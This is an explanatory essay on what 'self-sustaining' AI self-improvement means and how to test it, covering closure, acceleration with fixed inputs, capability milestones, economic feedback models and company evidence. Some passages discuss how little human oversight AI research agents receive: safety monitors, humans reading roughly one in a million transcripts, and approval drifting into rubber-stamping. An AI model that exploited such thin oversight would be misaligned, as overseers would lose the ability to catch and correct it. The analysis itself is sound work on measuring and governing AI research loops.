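# What "self-sustaining" AI self-improvement means, and how to tell whether a research loop has reached it

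## The AI research loop and three meanings of "self-sustaining"

An AI research loop is an arrangement in which AI systems help to improve AI, and the improved systems then do the next round of research. People have speculated about such loops since the 1960s, usually under the names "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" (often shortened to RSI), and for most of that time there was no loop to look at. Now there are several. AISI's *Technical primer*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments for the companies that build them. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps, using a computer much as a programmer would.)

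People who say this loop is "self-sustaining", or soon will be, may mean one of three things. They may mean that it needs no human work, that its feedback is strong enough to speed up progress without extra staff or chips, or only that it contains a system with some stated skill, such as an automated researcher. A loop can have any one of these properties without the other two.

### One turn of the loop

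Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that models would learn mathematics faster if the hard problems came later in training. The researcher, or an agent, turns the idea into a specification, codes it, and writes an evaluation to detect any gain. The team trains a small model with the change and compares it with an otherwise identical model trained without it. If the gain persists in larger tests, the change goes into the core training run, the long and expensive run that produces the company's next main model. People and agents monitor that run for bugs and unsafe behaviour. The company then evaluates the finished model and deploys it, including to its own researchers. Their agents now run on the better model, so the researchers have better help with their next idea.

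OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives much the same sequence and warns that a failure at any one step can hold up the whole loop. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides a more detailed task list, modelled on the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. It sorts the work into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It splits these into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective. The list also describes how humans do research, and future systems might make progress in a very different way.

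AI's share of the work varies a lot from one category to the next. OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to classify the output of its own coding agents, and found that every kind of research activity had grown between January and August 2026, while high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Running experiments towards a fixed goal is where AI is strongest. In a test that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, repeats with each release, the model has to make some training code run as fast as possible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3-fold for its best model of May 2025 and about 52-fold for that of April 2026; a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. (The size of the speedup depends heavily on how sloppy the starting code is, so the comparison matters more than the multiple.)

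Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The result covers only one technique and comes from an early version of the test, but it measures the ability to find new methods, which the speedup test leaves out.

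### What goes into it

The loop consumes human labour, computing power ("compute") and data. Compute comes in three kinds. Training compute produces the final model. Experiment compute tests ideas along the way, and much more of it is used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs made up only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Inference compute runs finished models, which in this loop are the AI researchers. It used to be a negligible research input, but by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Data covers the text that models learn from and the exercises and practice environments that companies build for later stages of training.

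Besides a model, the loop produces knowledge of how to train models with less compute. The usual measure of that knowledge is algorithmic efficiency, which economists write as *A*. The less training compute it takes to reach a given level of performance, the higher *A* is. As an example, Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

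Economists measure how strongly one quantity affects another with elasticity, the percentage change in the second caused by a one percent change in the first, with everything else fixed. Suppose a restaurant hires 10 percent more cooks, keeps the same stoves, and serves 4 percent more meals. The elasticity of meals with respect to cooks is 0.4. It is below one because the cooks have to wait for the stoves, and it would fall further if the owner kept hiring. Elasticities multiply along a chain of effects. If 1 percent more meals brings in only 0.5 percent more revenue, because the owner has to cut prices to fill the tables, then 1 percent more cooks brings in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 percent more revenue.

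In the research loop, better algorithms make more capable models, which then find better algorithms faster. We can therefore ask the same question about the whole loop as about the cooks: if algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent, by what percent does the speed of discovery rise?

### Closure, acceleration, milestone

*Closure* means that the loop keeps producing improvements with no human work in it. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for something very close to this, a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and say that Anthropic is not there yet. AISI's primer uses the term the same way.

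Closure concerns who does the work, not how fast or at what cost. A system that could build its successor at a hundred times the cost of a human team would still satisfy Favaro and Clark's wording. Cunningham and colleagues include cost in a neighbouring term, "R&D automatability", which requires AI to make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers *at an equal cost*. They also distinguish being able to automate research from actually doing it, since a company might keep its researchers because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly.

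*Self-sustaining acceleration*, the central definition in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, is AI progress that speeds up through its own feedback while outside inputs such as human labour and compute stay fixed. A thousand researchers may keep working in the loop indefinitely, as long as the acceleration doesn't depend on hiring more. Compute must also stay fixed, because a company that doubles its computing power every few months could see faster progress with no feedback at all.

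"Acceleration" here means that the doubling time shrinks, for example from twelve months to ten and then eight. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every twelve months, year after year, progress is fast but isn't accelerating in this sense. Acceleration happens when the answer to the question about the loop as a whole is more than one percent. The same paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, so a loop could accelerate for a while and then hit a bottleneck without ever exploding.

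A *capability milestone* is a stated level of AI skill, such as matching the best human AI researcher. In 2025, OpenAI set itself the milestone of building an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said in September 2026 that it had reached this milestone. A milestone alone doesn't show whether a research loop sustains itself. It becomes relevant under the further hypothesis that a system with the stated skill would set off a runaway loop. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made that hypothesis explicit in 2025, when they called AI able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company a "critical threshold". The hypothesis may be true, but a skill test can't establish it because it is a claim about the strength of feedback.

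A fourth use, looser than the other three, counts any feedback, so AI is improving itself if it helps to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues remark that a definition this wide could include almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Smiths used iron hammers to make better iron hammers, and engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades. Meeting this definition doesn't mean that progress will accelerate. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that the feedback from existing technology to new discoveries falls well short of what acceleration requires, and steady progress has taken more and more research effort.

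*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of machine-learning research, uses a slightly stricter definition than the loose one. A gain must strengthen the system's capacity to produce further gains, so repeated optimisation alone is not enough. By that standard, Wen finds some real cases in limited settings, but none that reliably accelerate.

### Good's missing premise

People have confused these meanings for about as long as they have written about the subject. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It doesn't follow, because an explosion depends on how fast the machines get better, and the premise that each machine can design a better one doesn't determine the size of each step or the time it takes.

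Every machine could design a better one, as Good supposed, without producing an intelligence explosion. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, and the gains then halve with each generation to 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21 percent better than the first. If every gain is instead 10 percent, but the first takes a year and each one after that takes twice as long as the one before, there will be only five improvements in 31 years. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may never come if ideas become harder to find or some necessary input runs short.

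Later writers saw that Good's argument needed another premise. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 proposed a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This more or less rules out the series with shrinking steps but allows the one with lengthening steps. The thesis is also an empirical claim, which might hold for one stretch of AI progress and fail for the next. Until someone has measured whether it holds, there is no basis for Good's word "unquestionably".

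### Who means what

Cunningham's June 2026 survey collects definitions from Good onwards and finds that most of the terms were coined once and never used again. A few, including "recursive self-improvement", became common but have no settled meaning. Jack Clark, the co-author of Anthropic's closure definition, distinguished in his newsletter that same month between a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system autonomously designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI companies begins to compound.

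Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the economics paper, grouped public users of the term by what they mean by it in a short note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who apply it to any feedback. Nathan Lambert, also an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark reserve it for full autonomy. All of them agree that the term refers to feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but they differ on how much feedback, or how much independence from people, it requires.

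Whitfill and Cunningham stopped using "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as a technical term and instead asked how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. This seems right, because two people may agree on every fact about what happens inside the companies and still disagree about whether RSI began years ago or hasn't begun. People can estimate the strength of feedback, even if badly at first, and then debate and revise their estimates.

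### Where the meanings come apart

A closed loop can still slow down. Good's series with the shrinking steps is an example, if machines do all the designing. Favaro and Clark expect a closed loop's pace to depend entirely on the supply of compute and on how quickly the systems find new efficiencies. If compute stays fixed and efficiencies get harder to find, the loop slows down but continues to run without people.

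The loop can also accelerate while people are still part of it. Favaro and Clark think that the evidence from Anthropic already implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, because each person, freed from other tasks, can steer more of the work. The evidence supports this less than it seems to, because steering more work per person raises the level of output, while acceleration in the strict sense requires each improved model to shorten the wait for the next gain with the same staff. Human involvement also limits the speedup. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that haven't sped up cap the pace of the whole. If choosing directions is 5 percent of the work and gets no faster, making the other 95 percent instantaneous speeds up the whole by only a factor of 20. Research could still speed up a lot before it reached that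 cap.

OpenAI reached its research intern milestone without either of the other two properties. People still set the company's priorities and judge its results. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated in September that the feedback at the leading companies was getting stronger but was still too weak for acceleration.

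| Case | Runs without human work? | Speeds up with outside inputs fixed? | Milestone reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed but slowing: AI systems do all the research, and each generation improves less than the one before | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Accelerating with people inside: a staff of constant size chooses the problems, and each better model shortens the wait for the next gain | No | Yes | Possibly |
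| Milestone with neither: OpenAI's automated research intern, September 2026 | No | No, on Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate | Yes |

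## Decide what is held fixed

Suppose an AI company's staff and chips stay constant, and a 1 percent improvement in its algorithms raises its speed of discovery by 0.7 percent. Progress slows down, because 0.7 is less than 1. Now suppose the company spends its revenue on more chips. Better algorithms attract customers, their money buys chips, and the chips run experiments that lead to better algorithms. The same 1 percent improvement may now raise the speed of discovery by more than 1 percent, even though the models and the researchers are no better than before.

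We can't say whether this loop is self-sustaining until we decide whether the chips are part of it. Cunningham and colleagues require outside inputs to stay fixed. Economists call an input "outside" when the model doesn't explain where it comes from, so compute is an outside input in a model of software research but an inside one in a model that includes chip factories.

### Three boundaries

The narrowest boundary in common use includes only software: algorithms, code, training data and the organisation of research. Human labour and the stock of chips are held fixed. This loop runs quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately. The slowest step is probably training a new model, which can take three months or more, though developers can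 also improve an existing model several times between training runs.

The number of AI researchers can grow even when the stock of chips is fixed. If better software lets each chip run twice as many copies of a model, the AI workforce doubles, and that gain belongs inside the boundary. Such gains can be large. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with software responsible for a substantial part. A company may also speed up research a good deal by moving chips from other uses to AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Such shifts have to stop when there are no more chips to move, so a fair test also fixes how the company divides its compute.

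A wider boundary includes the design and manufacture of chips. Human labour and the money spent on chips stay fixed, but compute can grow because each dollar buys more of it. AI systems already help to design chips, and with better robots they could do more of the production. One turn of this loop takes years because it requires manufacturing the new chip in quantity and building a data centre for it.

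The widest boundary goes around the whole economy. AI raises output, which pays for more compute and data. Only the human workforce and the share of output that people invest stay fixed. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, traces how investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and how the resulting growth funds more investment. The incentive to keep this loop going could be very strong. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run, does the job of a knowledge worker, and earns $20 or even $200 an hour.

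This loop can be slower still, because people have to decide to invest before anyone can build. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors would rather raise spending tenfold at a time, checking the returns after each step, than commit to a thousandfold increase at once. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Local opposition can also block construction, and it stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

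The "economy" can be as small as one company. Cunningham and colleagues let output stand for either GDP or the revenue of a single AI firm, and they regard it as self-evident that the single-firm version is already operating. But the leading AI companies finance most of their spending from outside investment rather than revenue. That money is part of the loop only if investors put in more because the models got better. Otherwise it is an outside input, and counting it as feedback overstates the strength of the loop.

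### Two stocks that feed each other

If only algorithmic efficiency accumulates, one elasticity determines whether progress accelerates. If chips accumulate too, there are four elasticities to consider, and with data there are nine. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for explosive growth, meaning growth with ever shorter doubling times. It models a network of research sectors, such as software and hardware, in which ideas get harder to find but progress in one sector makes the others more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

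The company from the beginning of this section illustrates the condition. It has two stocks, algorithms and chips, and spends a fixed share of its revenue on new chips. The numbers are invented.

| Effect on | of 1 percent better algorithms | of 1 percent more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of finding better algorithms | +0.7 percent | +0.4 percent |
| Speed of adding chips | +0.5 percent | +0.6 percent |

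The 0.7 describes the software loop with chips fixed. More chips also help to find algorithms by running more experiments and more AI researchers (0.4). Better algorithms increase the revenue that the company can spend on chips (0.5), and more chips also increase it by serving more customers (0.6). Neither stock can accelerate alone. The relevant number is 0.7 if chips stay fixed and 0.6 if algorithms stay fixed.

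If both stocks rise by 1 percent, the company finds algorithms 1.1 percent faster (0.7 + 0.4) and adds chips 1.1 percent faster (0.5 + 0.6). Both speeds rise by more than the stocks do, so the percentage growth rate of each stock increases.

That 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue. For any table of this kind, there is a mix of percentage increases in the stocks that changes the speeds by the same percentages multiplied by a common factor, called an eigenvalue. If there are several eigenvalues, the largest is the dominant one. In this example the mix is equal parts algorithms and chips, but with other numbers it might be two parts to one. Davidson and colleagues prove that, for any number of stocks, growth becomes explosive when the dominant eigenvalue is greater than one.

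In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give a shortcut for two stocks. Algorithms alone fall short of one by 0.3 and chips alone by 0.4, and the product of these gaps is 0.12. The product of the two links between the stocks is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The pair passes because 0.20 is greater than 0.12. If each link were half as strong, their product would be 0.05, the eigenvalue would drop to about 0.88, and growth would slow down. If either link were zero, the other wouldn't help, because the feedback has to run from algorithms to chips and back.

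A loop can also pass while accelerating very slowly. Suppose that both of the company's stocks double in twelve months. With an eigenvalue of 1.1, the next doubling takes about 11.2 months and the one after that about 10.4, and the model reaches infinity in roughly 15 years. With an eigenvalue of 1.01, reaching infinity takes about 145 years. Physical limits would intervene well before infinity in either case. A claim that a loop has crossed the threshold is therefore incomplete without estimates of how far it has crossed and how long a doubling takes now.

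### What the economic loop adds

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues reduce the eigenvalue condition to a sum of three channels, which has to exceed one. The first is the software loop. In the second, capable models raise output, which pays for the training compute and data that produce more capable models. In the third, output pays for experiment and inference compute, which speed up the research. If AI doesn't raise output, both economic channels are zero, and the software loop alone has to exceed one.

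The channel through training compute and data doesn't involve algorithms. An economy could in principle accelerate because AI earns money that buys bigger training runs, even if AI never contributed an idea to AI research. In a review of the economics of AI that could do essentially all work, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not. So passing the test at the level of the whole economy is not evidence that AI research has become self-sustaining.

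Three things determine whether the economy in Davidson and colleagues' model passes: labour's share of income, how steeply returns diminish in each field of technology, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by the same four economists, puts the automation threshold at a surprisingly low 13 percent of tasks if automation is equal in all sectors. Automating 8 percent would double long-run growth. Hardware research matters most, because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those of other fields. Automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. In one simulation, AI automates all software research and just 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and output goes to infinity within six years.

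The threshold of AI doing 13 percent of the world's work depends on an assumption that 1 percent more AI labour always raises output by a fixed percentage, however much AI labour there already is. Under that assumption, tasks that only humans can do never become a bottleneck, though in a real company they might. The economists consider such bottlenecks important, and they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. But then the outcome depends on the speed of automation as well as its extent, so no single percentage can serve as the threshold.

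### Narrow and broad capability

Output rises only if AI is useful outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from *broad* capability, which produces value in the rest of the economy. The software loop depends only on narrow capability. A system could become very good at making training runs cheaper, and so speed up algorithmic progress, while remaining mediocre at running a clinic or negotiating a contract.

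Broad capability accelerates as well only if enough of the algorithmic progress passes through to it. Suppose the total feedback elasticity in software is 1.2, so that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises its growth rate by about 15 percent. Suppose also that each doubling cuts the pass-through by about 19 percent, perhaps because the remaining practical skills depend on data that nobody has collected. Since 1.15 × 0.81 is about 0.93, the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 7 percent with each doubling, even as algorithmic progress accelerates.

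The split is less clean in practice. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to whatever is easy to check, including much of programming and mathematics, and programming alone brings in a lot of revenue. A system working to raise benchmark scores might also find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help nearly everywhere. Still, a narrow acceleration could pass the software test and do little to pay for chips. Chan and colleagues see a benefit in narrow acceleration, because society has more time to respond if AI becomes superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally.

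### Whether to fix compute

The main reason to hold compute fixed is to isolate the software loop, since extra chips can speed up progress without any feedback. The test also suits the timescale that worries people most. Chan and colleagues are concerned about years of progress being compressed into months, and new chip factories can contribute almost nothing in a few months. Cunningham and colleagues likewise calibrate their model without the economic loops, partly for simplicity and partly because those loops are slower.

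The fixed-compute test is also the stricter one. A loop that passes it will pass within any wider boundary too, as long as the added links do no harm. But a loop can fail it and still pass once revenue can buy more chips, as the company with the 0.7 does.

No leading company holds its compute fixed, so there is no record of what happens when one does. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about chips and prices. Research compute grew exponentially, and on a logarithmic plot its slope was nearly the same as that of the length of tasks AI can complete. Because the two trends are so close to parallel, we can't tell from them how much of the progress would have happened without the additional chips. Chan and colleagues expect returns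 to research to be lower with compute fixed than the historical estimates suggest, because some algorithms bring large gains only at scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this, a formula in which better algorithms add nothing unless training compute grows to match them. If the chips stay fixed, capability eventually stops rising. But they also suggest why past experience might exaggerate how much fixed compute limits progress. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit enormous training runs because they expected to have the compute for them. If they had the same chips for years, they would have good reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic researchers already do.

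Holding compute fixed still seems the right test for a claim about the next year, as long as anyone who uses actual progress as evidence subtracts the effect of chips that were already on order. A claim about the next decade has to include chips bought with AI's earnings, so whether it holds will depend on investors, builders and the rest of the economy as much as on AI research.

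## Test whether the loop runs without people

Closure is the easiest of the three meanings to test once we have drawn the boundary and fixed the compute. The test is to remove the people, leave the machines and their computing budget unchanged, and see whether improvements keep coming. No AI company has reported doing this to its own research, so anyone judging a claim of closure has to rely on a thought experiment and on indirect evidence, including a few small loops that ran more or less by themselves.

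### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra worked out the thought experiment in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, an April 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She starts by observing that every major industry would still lose all its output without people. Farms have far more machinery than a thousand years ago, but if nobody could do any farm work, the tractors would stand still and we would starve just as our ancestors would have.

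*Adequacy* is the first time that this loss falls below 100 percent, so that machines alone produce something, however slowly. *Parity* is the first time that removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people would. *Supremacy* is the first time that removing the people would raise output. Chess is already there. A computer alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner, who can at best agree with every move. (The title counts six milestones because Cotra applies all three both to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants.)

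The two losses don't have to add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farms would probably lose well over 90 percent of their yield without machinery, and they would lose all of it without farmers. A company can therefore truthfully report that most of its output depends on AI, even if its AI could produce nothing alone.

Suppose an AI company keeps the same research staff for several years, and those people would find 40 improvements a year without AI. The numbers are invented.

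| Stage | Improvements a year, together | AI alone | People alone | Effect of removing people | Effect of removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 40 | −100% | −60% |
| Adequacy | 120 | 2 | 40 | −98% | −67% |
| Parity | 200 | 42 | 40 | −79% | −80% |
| Well past parity | 400 | 300 | 40 | −25% | −90% |
| Supremacy | 500 | 520 | 40 | +4% | −92% |

The loop can run without human work from the adequacy row onwards. At that row, the AI systems alone would find two improvements a year, which meets the definition of closure but is too slow for any sensible company to take people out of the loop.

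Parity is a weaker condition than it sounds. Both losses are measured from the same joint output, so parity only requires AI alone (42) to do better than people alone (40). In this example, the company would still lose 79 percent of its progress without its staff. Cotra earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25 percent, which she now describes as somewhat better than parity. In this example it is far beyond parity, because AI alone would have to find about seven times as many improvements to reach it. The gap depends on how much people and AI add to each other's work. Cotra admits that 25 percent is arbitrary, and warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast.

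In April 2026 Cotra thought that a company run by agents alone would probably grind to a halt within weeks, though she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that adequacy had already been reached. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year after that. The last interval is short because she expects parity to speed up progress massively, as if there were millions of researchers instead of thousands. Removing people from the loop doesn't test this assumption about the strength of feedback.

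### What the test has to control

Cotra points out that adequacy could easily go unnoticed, because nobody would bother to hand research over to systems that could barely do it. A company that looked for it would still have to design the test carefully.

When the staff leave, the agents still have a queue of experiments that people planned, so for the first few weeks their output partly reflects that planning. The test has to run until the queue is empty, and preferably until the loop has trained a new model and started using it for the research, because a system might be able to build a better successor that cannot build a better one itself.

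The company also has to decide which people to remove for the test. If the test covers only software, the technicians who replace failed chips can stay, because they maintain an input that the test holds fixed. The contractors who write practice problems for training have to leave, because the loop is supposed to produce those problems without people. Cotra's version replaces the staff with giant teams of agents. If those teams need more chips than the company already had, the test no longer holds compute fixed.

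There is more evidence about removing the AI systems than about removing the people. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI model of that name, analyses 769 task records from 56 people who worked on it. AI played some part in 96.5 percent of the tasks with a clear answer. Participants rated a third of the tasks as infeasible without AI and estimated that another 27 percent would have taken them more than eight hours. These estimates probably overstate what the project would lose without AI, because people with AI take on tasks that they would otherwise avoid or replace with simpler ones.

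A March 2026 poll at Anthropic partly addressed that problem by asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway. The median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI, which implies that output would fall by 75 percent if the AI went away. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. But even a 90 percent loss would not measure adequacy, as the farms show.

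Another of Anthropic's numbers looks more relevant. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, quotes the company's finding that its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. If the people mostly type "go on", removing them could make the sessions up to five times as fast. But if they supply an idea or a correction the agent couldn't have found, removing them would stop the work or send it in the wrong direction. The waiting time doesn't distinguish between these cases, but Anthropic could test them by letting a random sample of sessions continue without a human reply and comparing the results.

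### Can do and does do

Unlike adequacy, Cunningham and colleagues' "automatability" depends on cost. Suppose a human team finds an improvement for $1 million and agents find an equally good one for $20 million of computing time. The agents have passed the adequacy test, but the research isn't automatable until their cost falls to $1 million. Even then, the company may keep the team, perhaps because it doesn't trust unsupervised agents.

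A company in a race may also give its agents work that people would do better, because the agents finish it sooner. Pistillo and colleagues quote an AI company's admission that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". So a rising share of work done by AI is evidence of how the company uses its agents, but only indirect evidence of what would happen if the staff left.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for a direct measure of how much AI contributes to discovery by itself, and found mixed results that are hard to put on a common scale. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they have low success rates in complex debugging. The economists most want to see how autonomous systems perform on the real problems of training a language model, which benchmark questions only approximate.

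The best-known measurement of AI use is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Marina Favaro and P. Wright published in September 2026. It covers how much of the company's research and development AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic measured AI's share of the work on a scale from 0 to 5 that matches Epoch AI's. The share of work that AI "leads" (level 4) rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or above.

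Chan and colleagues describe the 26 percent as work that AI completed autonomously "with only high-level human supervision". That is a fair summary, but "autonomously" could mislead because "autonomous" is the name of level 5 on Epoch AI's scale. The 26 percent is work that AI "leads", which means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The rise to 26 percent in about half a year is very fast, but work at this level still involves people. The share of work at level 5 is the better measure of closure.

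Any such percentage also depends on how one weights the tasks. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours a month on each of ten tasks. AI then takes over nine of them completely, and the researcher spends all hundred hours on the tenth. AI does 90 percent of the work if the tasks are weighted by their original hours, but none if they are weighted by the researcher's current hours, because the automated tasks no longer take any human time. Both figures are correct, but neither shows how much progress would remain if the researcher left, which might be very little if the tenth task is choosing what to do next.

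A smaller study has more to say about which tasks lag behind. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search, asked nine core contributors to rate AI's autonomy in eleven kinds of task. On its five-level scale, AI reaches the top only if it identifies the research objectives itself. Just one of the 99 ratings was at the top. The team placed two tasks, running experiments and deployment engineering, at level 4, and seven others at level 3. Designing the model's architecture and designing its learning algorithm came last, at level 2. Those two are among the main sources of better algorithms, so on this project people still did much of the work that a closed software loop would most need from AI. (Nine people on a single project are a small sample, and other companies have stronger agents.)

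### Approval or work

Suppose that agents plan and carry out every experiment at a company, but a research director has to approve each large training run. If she approves every request, the loop would find the same improvements without her, perhaps a little sooner. If she sends back a third of the requests with comments and the agents' plans get better as a result, her judgement is one of the inputs to the research. We could test whether she contributes to the research or only gives permission by approving every request automatically and checking whether progress slows.

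Permission can still matter a great deal. A director who refuses a run because it looks dangerous lowers the loop's output, which may be why the company employs her. A loop that waits for her approval might be able to run without people, even though people can still stop it. Someone forecasting the speed of AI progress can ignore an approval that the company always gives, but someone assessing whether humans control the process cannot.

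Pistillo and colleagues divide the handover of AI research into three parts: execution, review, and decisions. Decisions include setting the direction and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse. They count the handover as complete only when no human has a role in any of the three. This standard is stricter than closure because it also rules out a person who only gives permission. On their reading of the public evidence, agents already do nearly all the execution and much of the review, while people still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

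They also take the 26 percent as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as safety assessments, to AI. This doesn't follow from the scale, because a person approves the output of every task that AI "leads". Their evidence on review is stronger. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged, which is no more than one in a million of all transcripts. But the monitors look for harmful behaviour rather than bad research, so these figures show that people review very few transcripts for safety but don't show how much human judgement goes into the research.

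People can go from doing work to only approving it without anyone deciding that they should. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and many of them now build tools to keep track of the agents instead. A person who used to check each result starts checking only a sample, and then perhaps only a summary. The organisation chart stays the same, and only an experiment like the automatic "yes" would show how much the person still contributes.

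### Four loops that mostly ran themselves

Researchers have built loops that run for hours or days without help, proposing changes, testing them and keeping the good ones. The strength of this evidence depends on what the system could change and who chose its goal and scoring method. A system that edits its own answers until they pass a test also runs a loop, but a much smaller one than a system that does AI research. In a full AI research loop, the improved system must also carry out the next round.

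AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, comes closest to that last requirement. An engineer supplies a program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Google's Gemini models suggest edits, a computer runs and scores each version, and the models then edit the best versions further. In one application, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips, which made the operation 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

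Because Gemini models also power AlphaEvolve, they helped speed up the training of their successors. Saving one percent of a frontier training run is worth a lot of money, but it is a small amount of feedback, since halving the training time would take 69 such savings, compounded. People also had to choose this operation as the target and put the result into use, and the next Gemini took months to arrive.

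Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, is a simpler loop. An agent edits a single file that contains the design and training procedure of a small language model. It trains the model for five minutes, measures how well the model predicts unseen text, keeps the change if the score has improved, and starts again. The agent can't edit the code that computes the score. Karpathy left it running for about two days on nanochat, his open-source project for training a small chatbot. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then checked that these also worked on a model twice as deep, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11 percent. However, the agent itself ran on a different, far larger model that didn't improve, so another two days would have started with the same agent and fewer easy improvements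 to find.

Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher (April 2026) worked on the more open-ended problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Nine agents worked in parallel and shared findings on a forum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. They designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent of the gap. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in a week.

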